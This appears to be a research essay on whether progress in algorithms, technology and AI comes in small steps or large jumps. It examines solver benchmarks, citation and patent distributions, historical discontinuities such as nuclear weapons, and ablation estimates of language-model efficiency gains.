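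Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared the best solvers available for each problem at the beginning and end of that period. On problems that both generations could solve within a day, better algorithms made linear programming nine times faster and integer programming 50 times faster, while hardware became about 20 times faster. But in one set of 240 integer problems, the old solvers couldn't finish 149 within a day, even on a modern computer. The new solvers typically solved each of these in under two minutes.

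A change like that is hard to capture in a single number. When Koch and colleagues counted each unsolved problem as though the old solver had finished it at the time limit, the overall gain was 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. They could raise the figure above 8,000-fold by adding penalties for failing to finish. They preferred to report the 50-fold gain and the newly solved problems separately.

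These solvers also offer some evidence about concentration, since an early lead in this field hasn't kept others from catching up. Gurobi roughly matched its rival CPLEX with its first release in 2009, although it had the benefit of Bixby's experience, as he had worked on both. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* reports that some of the solvers Chinese companies have launched since 2019 quickly joined the top performers.

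### What a lump looks like: clause learning

SAT solvers changed much more sharply in the late 1990s. Until then, the main method that could settle every problem was backtracking. The solver guesses that some statement is true, works out what follows, and makes another guess. When it reaches a contradiction, it goes back to the most recent guess and tries the opposite.

Suppose we use such a solver to plan a conference. It sets the start day to Monday, makes ten unrelated yes-or-no choices about things like catering, and then chooses between a large hall and a small one. Neither hall is free on Monday. The solver tries both halls, fails, changes the last of the ten choices, and tries both halls again. It repeats this for all 1,024 combinations of the ten choices, reaching 2,048 dead ends before it tries another day.

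A solver with clause learning identifies which guesses caused each contradiction and adds a condition that rules out that combination. After the first dead end, it records that Monday and the large hall don't go together. After the second, it records that the conference can't start on Monday, and goes straight back to that guess. It has reached two dead ends, compared with 2,048 for plain backtracking. With 20 unrelated choices, it would still reach two, while plain backtracking would reach about two million. Like merge sort, clause learning gives a bigger gain on bigger problems.

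Grace reproduces timings for nine problems collected by João Marques-Silva, one of the inventors of clause learning. Posit, a solver from 1994, solved two of them within half an hour. Grasp, a clause-learning solver from 1996, solved four and left five unsolved. The time for one problem fell from 311 seconds to 0.02, making it more than 15,000 times faster, and the time for another fell from 13.6 seconds to 0.22, making it about 60 times faster. Grace couldn't tell whether the solvers ran on the same hardware, and the first set of problems Marques-Silva had collected was meant to showcase fast progress.

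Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) provide a better-controlled comparison in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had written solvers of several generations in the same plain style, and the researchers ran his programs on 200 problems, allowing 15 minutes for each.

| Knuth's solver | Solved on a 1999 computer | Solved on a 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 6 | 4 |
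| Backtracking, after simplifying the problem | 4 | 45 |
| Clause learning | 31 | 98 |
| Clause learning, after simplifying the problem | 31 | 104 |

Twenty years of better hardware did not help plain backtracking, but clause learning raised the number of problems solved on the new machine from 4 to 98. The gain depends on the solver's other features, and falls from 94 problems to 59 if the solvers with and without clause learning both simplify each problem first. The change also took several years. By 2001, solvers combined clause learning with faster ways of keeping track of conditions and better rules for choosing the next guess. The winner of a 2019 competition, which included many later refinements, solved 195 of the 200 problems on the new machine.

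### New programs on old computers

In their main experiment, Fichte and colleagues compared 20 years of progress in software with 20 years of progress in hardware. They ran three solvers from 2016–2019 on a 1999 computer, where they solved 77, 98 and 106 problems, and three solvers from 1996–2003 on a 2019 computer, where they solved 71, 76 and 93. The newer solvers did slightly better on average, but each group of three solved 124 different problems between them.

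Bixby's comparison for integer programming is more one-sided. He estimates that 2015 software on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than 1991 software on a 2015 machine.

Chess gives a similar result. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that Stockfish, a modern chess program, could play at that level on an ordinary computer from 1994. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish's rating falls from 3,400 on modern hardware to about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 PC. These estimates imply that, with better software, home computers could have played superhuman chess years before any computer did.

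Progress in chess was mostly gradual. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined one long-running rating list from 1984 to 2018 and found no single jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The largest notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years. Grace attributes it to the program Rybka 3, but the list's organizers switched to faster computers at about the same time, so part of the jump came from hardware.

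Software and hardware gains are harder to separate than these contests suggest, because programmers write for the machines they have. In the SAT experiment, moving from the old computer to the new one raised the number of problems solved from 73 to 76 for Grasp and from 106 to 188 for Glucose, a solver from 2016. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore be adaptation to bigger computers. The online post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* came with a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for experiments measuring this in chess.

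### What the record predicts

If a forecaster assumes that AI algorithms will improve like those in computer science, the prediction depends on which algorithms they choose for comparison. The table converts several of these records to yearly rates and extends each for ten years, excluding hardware improvements.

| Record | Yearly improvement | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Median family, n = 1 thousand | 6% | 1.8x |
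| Median family, n = 1 billion | 28% | 12x |
| Linear programming, 1988–2004 | 66% | 160x |
| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | 12% | 3x |
| Integer programming, 1991–2015 | 80% | 360x |
| Integer programming, 2001–2020 | 22% | 7x |
| Fastest 14% of families | Over 1,000% | Over 25 billion times |

Hanson's typical figure of a doubling every two years is about 41% a year, or 32x in a decade. It falls within this range, but so would many other figures. Even the two rates for integer programming differ widely. They cover different periods and were measured differently. Bixby compared successive versions of commercial solvers and included problems that the older version failed to finish, while Koch and colleagues used the best of several solvers and excluded such problems.

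The averages also make progress look smoother than it is for any one problem. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites integer programming as an example of steady progress, with speed doubling every 13 months for 21 years, but notes that the curve is smooth partly because it combines many problems of varying difficulty. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 problems, and each one becomes a thousand times faster in a single jump at some point over 20 years. If 50 problems jump each year, the average speed (the geometric mean) rises by a steady 41% a year, which is Hanson's doubling every two years, even though no single problem improves steadily.

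If human-level ability depends on progress across a great many separate problems, as Hanson believes, a smooth average is the right guide to AI. If it depends mainly on one or two problems, the history of a single family of algorithms, such as those for maximum subarray or SAT, is more relevant, and a forecaster should expect long periods with little change and occasional very large jumps.

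## How large are single advances in science and technology?

Hanson's argument starts from a claim about innovation in general, with computing as one case. That claim is hard to test because no single unit of size suits a theorem, a drug and a bridge. Researchers have compared advances by how often later papers cite them, how much money they earn, and how many years of ordinary progress they equal. The results for citations and years of progress mostly fit Hanson's view, but earnings are much more concentrated in a few advances.

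### The citation curve

Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, compared papers from 14 fields. A paper with 100 citations is about 50 times more common in developmental biology than in aerospace engineering. But papers published in 1999 averaged about 39 citations in developmental biology and fewer than six in aerospace engineering. When they divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distributions for all 14 fields were nearly the same. By this measure, a 1999 aerospace paper with 20 citations did better for its field than a 1999 developmental biology paper with 100, scoring about 3.5 compared with 2.6.

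The shared curve is roughly lognormal, which means that the logarithms of the scores follow a bell curve. The variance of those logarithms, σ², sets how unequal the field is. On such a curve, the share of all citations that goes to the top fraction p of papers is

share = Φ(σ − z)

where Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x, and z is the point with a fraction p of the area to its right. Radicchi and colleagues estimated σ² at 1.3 for all the fields together. The formula then gives the top 13% of papers half of all citations. The individual fields varied somewhat around this value.

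| | σ² | Share of the top 10% of papers | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbiology | 1.0 | 39% | 9% |
| All fields together | 1.3 | 44% | 12% |
| Anesthesiology | 1.8 | 52% | 16% |

Hanson came across this finding in a 2018 review in *Science* and based his citation test on it, predicting that machine learning would fit the curve. The original study couldn't show whether it does, because its only computing category was cybernetics, with 704 papers from 1999.

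The curve is also less universal than the first study suggested. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, repeated the exercise with 184 fields. They took the top 10% of papers by score across all fields. If every field followed the same curve, about 10% of each field's papers should be in this group. The actual figure ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in research on paper and wood. It was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, while chance alone would put about 13 there. Many of the exceptions were fields in which papers attract few citations, and leaving out uncited papers improved the fit. Counting citations over three years instead of ten made the differences between fields much larger. This is a problem for Hanson's test, because the machine learning papers people argue about are usually recent.

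### Has anyone run the test?

No published study appears to have run the exact test Hanson described, which compares recent machine learning with a wide range of other fields, but several have measured something similar.

Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, corrected a bias in the usual measures of citation inequality. If a field publishes 1,000 papers and they receive only 500 citations, at least half the papers must go uncited, however fairly researchers choose what to cite. As a field grows and cites more, its citations therefore look more equal even if researchers choose what to cite in the same way as before. To remove this effect, Kim and colleagues resampled three groups, health research, the social sciences, and mathematics and computer science combined, to 30,000 papers and 30,000 citations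 a year each. The groups then looked very similar. Citations in mathematics and computer science were slightly more concentrated on some measures, with hints of a recent rise in concentration at the top.

Hanson would expect this, but the data end in 2014 and combine AI with the rest of computing and mathematics. Kim and colleagues also left out one extraordinarily well-cited paper from their main results for mathematics and computer science. Leaving it out made sense for studying general trends, but a test for rare, very large advances has to include such papers.

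Citations in computer science may already have been unusually concentrated before the rise of deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks that now dominates AI. *The skewness of computer science* (Franceschet, 2009) found that more than half the citations to journal papers from 1999 went to the top 7%, and more than half of those to conference papers went to the top 3%. Excluding uncited papers, as Radicchi and colleagues did, raises these top groups to about 9% of journal papers and 7% of conference papers, compared with 13% on the shared curve. One conference paper received 2,707 of the 38,837 citations in the sample, or 7%. Some of this inequality comes from pooling very different kinds of computer science, and Franceschet found less of it within individual journals and conferences.

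Citations have become more concentrated since then. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how unequally citations were distributed among 7.2 million computer science papers. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and close to 1 if one paper has nearly all of them. It rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, the year the transformer appeared. If citations followed a lognormal curve, the top 1% of papers' share of citations rose from about 13% to 19%. Growth in the field should have lowered the coefficient, if the bias that Kim and colleagues found applies here too.

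This counts somewhat against Hanson's prediction, but Lu and colleagues did not compare computer science with other fields over the same years. They also interpret the rise as a narrowing of attention. More than half of the moves they recorded between subfields of computer science were into AI. When researchers crowd into one area, its best-known papers receive more citations, even if the advances in them are no larger than before.

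Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (Miura and Sakata, 2025) found that citations to computer science preprints, which researchers post online before a journal has accepted them, were highly concentrated even without outliers such as the transformer paper. But citations were more unequal among preprints than in comparable journals in every field studied, and the gap was widest in condensed matter physics. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reports that citations are more unequal among papers using AI than among other papers in every field it covers, with the top 20% of papers using AI receiving about 80% of their citations. Franceschet's computer science journals had almost the same split in 1999, with 78% of citations going to the top 22%.

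Citation counts also differ a great deal among AI's own subfields. According to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), the transformer paper has more than 20,000 citations, while the most-cited papers on web search and information retrieval have around 150. The result of Hanson's test could therefore depend on which subfields the researcher counts as machine learning.

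A proper test would also need to examine the very top of the distribution. Golosovsky and Solomon (2012), in *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions*, studied 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s. One mathematical curve fitted 99.955% of them, but the remaining papers, fewer than 200, had more citations than the curve predicted. Two fields could therefore have almost the same distribution and still differ in their few largest advances, which are the ones in dispute.

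### What citations can miss

Even clear citation statistics might not show how large single advances are. Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, argues in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview* that ordinary citation statistics are compatible with sudden breakthroughs. The Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes, went unproved for about a century until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. Perelman built on Richard Hamilton's ideas from the 1980s, so the progress looks gradual in hindsight, but beforehand nobody knew whether Hamilton's approach would work or how many steps remained. Similarly, after the Wright brothers had flown, other people were still unsure how far away powered flight was, and many refused to believe they had flown even after public demonstrations.

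Citations in mathematics and engineering are spread out much as they are in other fields. Byrnes concludes that the statistics show only that many people in each field work on different problems, not whether a particular problem will be solved suddenly.

Hanson can accept both examples and still expect AI to advance gradually, since he thinks human-level AI depends on a great many separate problems. Byrnes's objection is strongest if human-level AI is more like a single theorem, and we can't determine from the citation record which of them is right. The examples do weaken Hanson's claim that people will have plenty of warning, because progress can be gradual even when no one can see how much is left.

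Another problem is that companies and armed forces have good reasons to hide their most important work, and unpublished work can't be cited. When readers raised this, Hanson answered that people who called recent progress in machine learning lumpy were pointing to published results, so published results were a fair place to look. That was a reasonable reply about AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had described in a paper, but it is less convincing when the leading companies keep their best methods secret.

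Hanson himself worried that citations might follow a paper's rank instead of the size of its advance. Suppose three papers in one field speed up a program by factors of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and three in another field do so by factors of 1.1, 2 and 1,000. If researchers in both fields cite the best paper 100 times, the next 30 times and the last 10 times, the two citation records are identical. Other factors probably affect citations too. Papers that already have many citations are easier to find and so tend to attract more. Miura and Sakata found that well-known authors have an especially large citation advantage in preprints, where no journal has vouched for the work.

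### Patents and money

The value of patents, Hanson's more direct measure, supports his argument less well. In *Technology policy for a world of skew-distributed outcomes*, Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff (2000) compared eight data sets on inventions from companies and universities. The most valuable 10% of inventions earned 48% to 93% of the total, depending on the data set.

This is compatible with the common observation that most innovations are small. In each of the two imaginary fields below, ten innovations are worth $100 million in total.

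| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Values in $ millions | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 15, 70 | 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 12, 24 |
| Innovations worth less than the average | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Share of value from the smallest eight | 15% | 64% |
| Share of value from the largest one | 70% | 24% |

Most innovations are small in both fields, but the small ones hold most of the value only in Field B. Field A has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are rare but too common to ignore. Hanson's claim is about where the value lies, so it requires real innovation to resemble Field B, but the patent data look more like Field A.

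*The size distribution of innovations revisited* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2007) measured how heavy the tail is. Among the largest innovations, the number worth at least v falls in proportion to v⁻ᵃ, so a smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. The paper estimated a at about 0.6 to 1 for financial returns and 3 to 5 for patent citations. At those values, inventions that earn at least ten times as much are four to ten times rarer, while patents with at least ten times as many citations are at least a thousand times rarer. When a is below 1, the largest invention can account for a substantial share of the total even in a very large sample. These estimates give some support to Hanson's worry about ranks. If citations greatly compress the differences in value between inventions, similar citation curves in two fields are weak evidence that the fields are equally lumpy.

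But the value of a patent also depends on the size of its market. A 2% fuel saving for every airliner is worth more than a tenfold improvement to a machine that only three laboratories use. Small technical steps can therefore have large payoffs, so the patent figures probably make technical progress look lumpier than it is. They also leave out the many minor improvements that nobody patents.

Progress also looks smoother when it comes from more innovations. If the top 10% of a thousand inventions share 80% of the value equally, each of those hundred contributes less than 1%, and progress in the economy as a whole will look smooth. In a narrow technology that depends on ten inventions, a single one could account for most of the progress. Hanson's reading of innovation research is therefore more likely to hold for whole economies and broad fields than for any one technology.

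### Jumps measured in years

Measuring performance itself avoids some of the difficulties with citations and money. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers began with about ninety suggestions, many from answers to questions on Facebook and Quora. From these they developed 21 case studies covering 38 trends, such as the length of the longest bridge and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

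For each new record, they calculated how far ahead of schedule it came:

jump in years = (new record − last record) / earlier progress per year − years since the last record

Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been two units a year. A new record of 800 is 200 units higher, which would normally take 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years ahead of the trend. When past growth was exponential, the researchers measured the jump against an exponential trend instead. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large.

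The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Many of these came from trends too irregular to predict the next record. When the researchers kept only clear departures from a well-defined trend, 14 large jumps remained. These were in 12 of the 38 trends and came from ten events.

On average, the 14 large, clear jumps contributed 14% of the total progress in a trend, or 16% on a logarithmic scale. In the trends that had at least one, the average was 38%. The rest wasn't all smooth, since it includes moderate and unclear jumps. Still, this is fairly good evidence for Hanson's view, because the researchers were looking for trends that might contain jumps.

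AI Impacts' study almost certainly overstates how often jumps occur, because people remember dramatic inventions and suggest those. AI Impacts acknowledges this and describes its result as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. A separate survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, classified 12 of 50 technologies as having had big discontinuities. If a closer look confirmed a third of those as large and clear, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends. One commenter thought even 8% might be too high. AI Impacts also examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them, but this bias is smaller.

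The size of a jump in years also depends on how fast the field was moving before it. In 1987, a new ceramic raised the record temperature for superconductivity, the ability to carry electricity without resistance. AI Impacts counts this as a 140-year jump because the record had been rising by only 0.41 degrees a year, which implies a gain of about 57 degrees. At the faster rate that followed, 5.7 degrees a year, the same gain would have been a ten-year jump.

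Finding no large jumps in a fast-moving field therefore doesn't show that its advances were small. If performance doubles every year, a ten-year jump requires improving performance about a thousandfold, and a hundred-year jump requires improving it by a factor of about 10³⁰. Computing has improved quickly for decades, which may help explain why the study found no jump of more than ten years in telecommunications capacity or in the chess ratings described earlier.

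The measured size of an advance also depends on the choice of trend line. The *Great Eastern*, an exceptionally large steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if we assume ship size grew exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if we fit a curve whose growth rate rises over time.

### What the large jumps had in common

Several of the largest jumps came from replacing one physical method with another. Until 1858, a message could cross the Atlantic only as fast as a ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable carried messages as electrical signals, a jump of 2,085 years, but it failed within weeks, and a lasting cable came only in 1866. In 1919, the first nonstop flight across the ocean, made in a converted bomber, put the speed at which a military load could cross 351 years ahead of its earlier trend. The Soviet R-7 missile produced a jump of about 500 years in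 the same trend in 1957.

Other jumps needed no new principle. The Eiffel Tower was roughly 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the height of the tallest structure ever built, mainly because hardly anyone had tried to build much higher for centuries. The *Great Eastern* was also an unusually ambitious use of existing shipbuilding methods. In cases like these, somebody decided to spend far more than anyone had before.

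The kind of measure made a large difference as well.

| Kind of measure | Trends | With a jump of at least 10 years | With a jump of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A basic physical quantity, such as the brightness of a lamp | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 2 | 0 |
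| Other kinds, such as the total number of books produced | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Jumps were common in single features, which engineers can push to an extreme by sacrificing others. They were rarer in measures of how well a product did its job. Eli Whitney's famous cotton gin, for example, was only 10 to 25 years ahead of earlier machines. With six trends of this kind, the pattern is only suggestive, but it is a reason to expect fewer jumps in a technology's overall usefulness than in any one feature.

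Some important inventions changed the pace of progress more than they caused a sudden jump. The number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards. The Wright brothers' success surprised people, but their longest flight on the first day lasted less than a minute. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, made that jump of 19 years in 1956. The record then rose by 129 miles per hour a year, up from 16 before the jump.

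### Nuclear weapons and thresholds

Nuclear weapons are one of the exceptions Hanson accepts. AI Impacts estimates that they put energy per unit of weight about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in explosives. The same study found no clear jump in energy per dollar, although the evidence on cost is weak. The first bombs were extremely expensive because their uranium and plutonium were so hard to produce.

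The small advances that led up to this jump produced no explosion because a nuclear bomb depends on a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split others. Suppose each split causes k more on average. After 80 rounds, a single split leads to an average of k⁸⁰ splits in the latest round. If k is 0.9, that is about 0.0002, so the reaction has almost certainly died out. If k is 1.1, it is about 2,000 and still growing. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 is a great deal of progress but doesn't produce a bomb, while a step half that size, from 0.9 to 1.1, makes an explosion possible.

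Explosive power jumped with the first nuclear weapons, although the supply of enriched uranium and the understanding of chain reactions had grown in steps. The same could happen in AI if a useful ability appears only once several components are good enough. Citations would be a poor guide to such a threshold, since each paper leading up to it might look unremarkable.

Most technologies start out weak, which gives people time to react. The first lasers, for example, had little practical use. The builders of the atomic bomb had strong reasons to skip that stage. They were working in secret during a war, and they had so little fissile material that building a militarily useless test device would have been a serious waste. The bomb's arrival was therefore sudden partly because of these circumstances, and AI developers who can test small, cheap versions of an idea are in a different position.

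People who understood the physics had some warning. Measurements of atomic masses already showed how much energy the nucleus held, and after the discovery of fission in 1938 physicists quickly saw that a bomb might be possible. A forecaster in the 1930s who only extended the trend in conventional explosives would have had no reason to expect a weapon thousands of times more powerful. The inside view was much more informative than the outside view here, at least for people who knew which evidence mattered.

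The jump equaled 7,000 years of earlier progress but gave the United States a lead of only four years. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, with the help of stolen designs.

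## Has AI itself advanced by many small steps or a few large ones?

For years, people argued about whether AI advanced by many small steps or a few large ones mostly by pointing to famous systems. Researchers have since measured how much each improvement in language models contributed, and the results depend heavily on how much compute the models use.

### AlphaGo Zero and ImageNet

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, emphasized how simple AlphaGo Zero was. It ran on four of Google's specialized AI chips, became superhuman after three days of playing itself, and used one neural network where earlier versions had used two. He thought this counted against Hanson for three reasons. The program needed no human Go theory, so architecture seemed to matter more than accumulated knowledge. DeepMind had pulled ahead without relying on components from a wide market of specialist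 companies. And in about two years, computer Go had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far better than any human.

That argument combines lumpiness, concentration and pace. Two years of very fast progress could have come in several steps, and DeepMind did produce several versions of AlphaGo in that time. Yudkowsky attributed DeepMind's lead to Google's chips, DeepMind's skill in using existing ideas, or both, and neither would be a large discovery. He also admitted that he hadn't predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against such rapid progress.

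We can use made-up numbers to check Hanson's reply that one outlier hardly changes a distribution. Suppose 2% of notable advances are very large in a smooth field and 10% in a lumpy one. Among 100 advances, the chance of at least one very large one is 87% in the smooth field and almost 100% in the lumpy field, so finding one is very weak evidence of lumpiness. The chance of two in a row among the 100 is about 4% in the smooth field and 60% in the lumpy one, so finding such a pair would multiply the odds of lumpiness by about 16. Hanson's reply is therefore strong if AlphaGo Zero was the most striking of many results, but weaker if only a few results could have tested the two views.

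After Hanson's 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a reader raised a different example, the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. Error rates had fallen by more than ten percentage points in four years, mostly because researchers had scaled up one type of neural network. Hanson answered that the progress looked much less unusual relative to the hardware and other resources devoted to it. He added that some subfield is always moving faster than the rest, so the question is whether the fast one is unusually large. This second point has become less convincing because neural networks went on to dominate AI.

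AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measured the contest's most famous jump. In 2010 and 2011, every team mislabeled at least a quarter of the images. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet mislabeled only 16.4%. That was three years ahead of the earlier trend if the trend is linear in the error rate, four if it is linear in the logarithm of the error rate, and six if it is linear in the reciprocal. All three are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate jump. But two earlier contests are too few to establish a trend, and a ten-year jump in the raw error rate would have required a program that made almost no mistakes. The calculation also ignores compute, so it can't test Hanson's point about resources.

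### Measuring better methods in units of compute

A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given result. Researchers often treat this gain as a fixed number, but Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of compute, so a method might have a gain of 5 in a small training run and 50 in a large one. A method whose gain changes in this way is a *scale-dependent improvement*.

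The earlier estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* made gains depend on the date. It began with a formula that predicts a model's pretraining loss from its number of parameters, N, and the amount of training text, D. It then replaced N with an "effective" model size that grows every year even if the actual size stays the same:

effective N = N × exp(a(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year, Y₀ is a starting year, and a is a rate estimated from the data. The method treats the amount of text the same way. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, which Gundlach and colleagues convert to a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. But the formula can only produce smooth exponential growth, so we can't use the result to judge whether progress came in many small steps or a few large ones.

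Ho himself has since criticized this approach in Epoch AI's newsletter, saying it falsely assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine. The study also had little good data, as Ho told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL.

Fast estimates also leave unclear where the gains came from. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model almost six years after OpenAI released GPT-2. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain each year, V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models' algorithms don't look very different.

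### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains with ablation experiments. They built a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters and modern components, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87x |
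| AdamW, a method of adjusting the parameters during training | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding, a way to represent the order of words | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | 1.17x |
| Changing how the size of the adjustments falls during training | Less than 1.05x |

These are the small steps that Hanson would expect, but their effects overlap. When the researchers reversed four design changes at once, efficiency fell by 1.33x, compared with the 3.55x predicted from the separate results. Comparing the modern transformer with the type of network it replaced showed a gain of 7.9x, while multiplying the individual gains predicted 21.7x. The researchers compare reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together, which would make the modern engine look more important than it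 was.

The overlap also affects the measure of lumpiness, because log gains can be added only if the improvements multiply. Here the actual log gain was about a third smaller than predicted, since log(7.9)/log(21.7) is about 0.67. For the four design changes alone, it was more than three-quarters smaller. Multiplying the gains from published papers would therefore exaggerate both total progress and the contribution of small improvements.

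Even with rough allowances for other known improvements, including better data, the total at this small scale was about 76x. The earlier estimate of 22,000x was about 290 times as large.

### Advantages that grow with scale

Before the transformer, many of the best language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read text one piece at a time and carry a memory forward. A transformer can compare all the pieces of a passage with one another in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss for each amount of compute:

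loss = 1.9 + A × C⁻ᵅ

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Each kind of network has its own constants A and α, and extra compute helps more when α is larger. They found an α of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To halve its avoidable loss, the transformer needs 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times more compute, while the LSTM needs about 31,000 times more. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 18-fold each time the target for avoidable loss is halved. Within the range of the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9x to 29x.

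The older transformer, with the four design changes reversed, had an α of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093. Those changes helped by a roughly constant factor, while the switch from LSTMs became more valuable as models grew.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports similar results from an earlier experiment on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5x, while published results suggested a gain of 10–50x from the transformer at large scale. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of past gains to methods that need a lot of compute. The transformer's share of the combined gain from these four improvements is smaller, between 65% and 76% on a log scale.

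The other large change was in how to divide training compute between model size and amount of text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. With 100 times more compute, the Kaplan rule makes the model about 29 times larger and uses 3.5 times more text, while the Chinchilla rule increases each about tenfold.

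Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching to the newer rule. It gives 1.2x for a training run of 10²⁰ operations, 3.7x for the budget they consider typical for 2023 (1.3 × 10²²) and about 18x for 10²⁴. The gain was therefore small when Kaplan and colleagues did their work, and it grew as companies trained larger models. The switch also corrected earlier advice, which was wrong partly because it was based on tests of models that were too small. Developers had less to gain if they had never followed that advice, and for many models outsiders don't know which rule the developer used.

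Scale-dependent improvement is common in the rest of computer science, so it doesn't set AI apart. Merge sort's advantage over bubble sort, for example, also grows with the size of the problem, and Sherry and Thompson counted only improvements of this type in their survey. But dependence on scale does make AI's progress look more like the record of step counts, which has large and infrequent gains, than like the smoother record of solver timings.

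### Where the 88% comes from

Combining the experiments with published estimates, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360x at the 2023 budget. We can divide it up by log gain:

| Change | Gain | Log gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan scaling | 352x | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6x | 0.41 | 12% |

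Two changes therefore account for 88%, compared with about 39% for the two largest steps in Bixby's record of integer programming. On this evidence, a few large steps contributed a much larger share of the progress in language models than in commercial solvers, which favors Yudkowsky's view.

The total is very uncertain. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations. The 2023 figure extends the curves to budgets about 100,000 times larger. Changing the difference between the two values of α by up to 25% in either direction gives totals from 485x to 35,860x, even with the curves held fixed at a point within the experiments. The share from the two large changes is less sensitive. If the other changes still contribute 2.6x, that share is 85% of the log gain at the low end and 91% at the high end.

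More seriously, the reconstruction may leave out many small improvements. It falls short of the earlier 22,000x estimate by a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data, better ways of splitting up text, or other changes the researchers didn't test. If the earlier total is right and small improvements make up the whole difference, the share of the two large changes falls to 72%. Better training settings could also narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs.

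The study ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. It cites an estimate that reasoning improves models about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, although reasoning models cost more to run. Multiplying the 3,360x gain by ten to include reasoning would reduce the first two changes' share to 69%, but those two changes and reasoning would together account for 91%.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

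Progress looks much smoother in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2, about 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Every contestant uses the same text and eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the code for every record is public.

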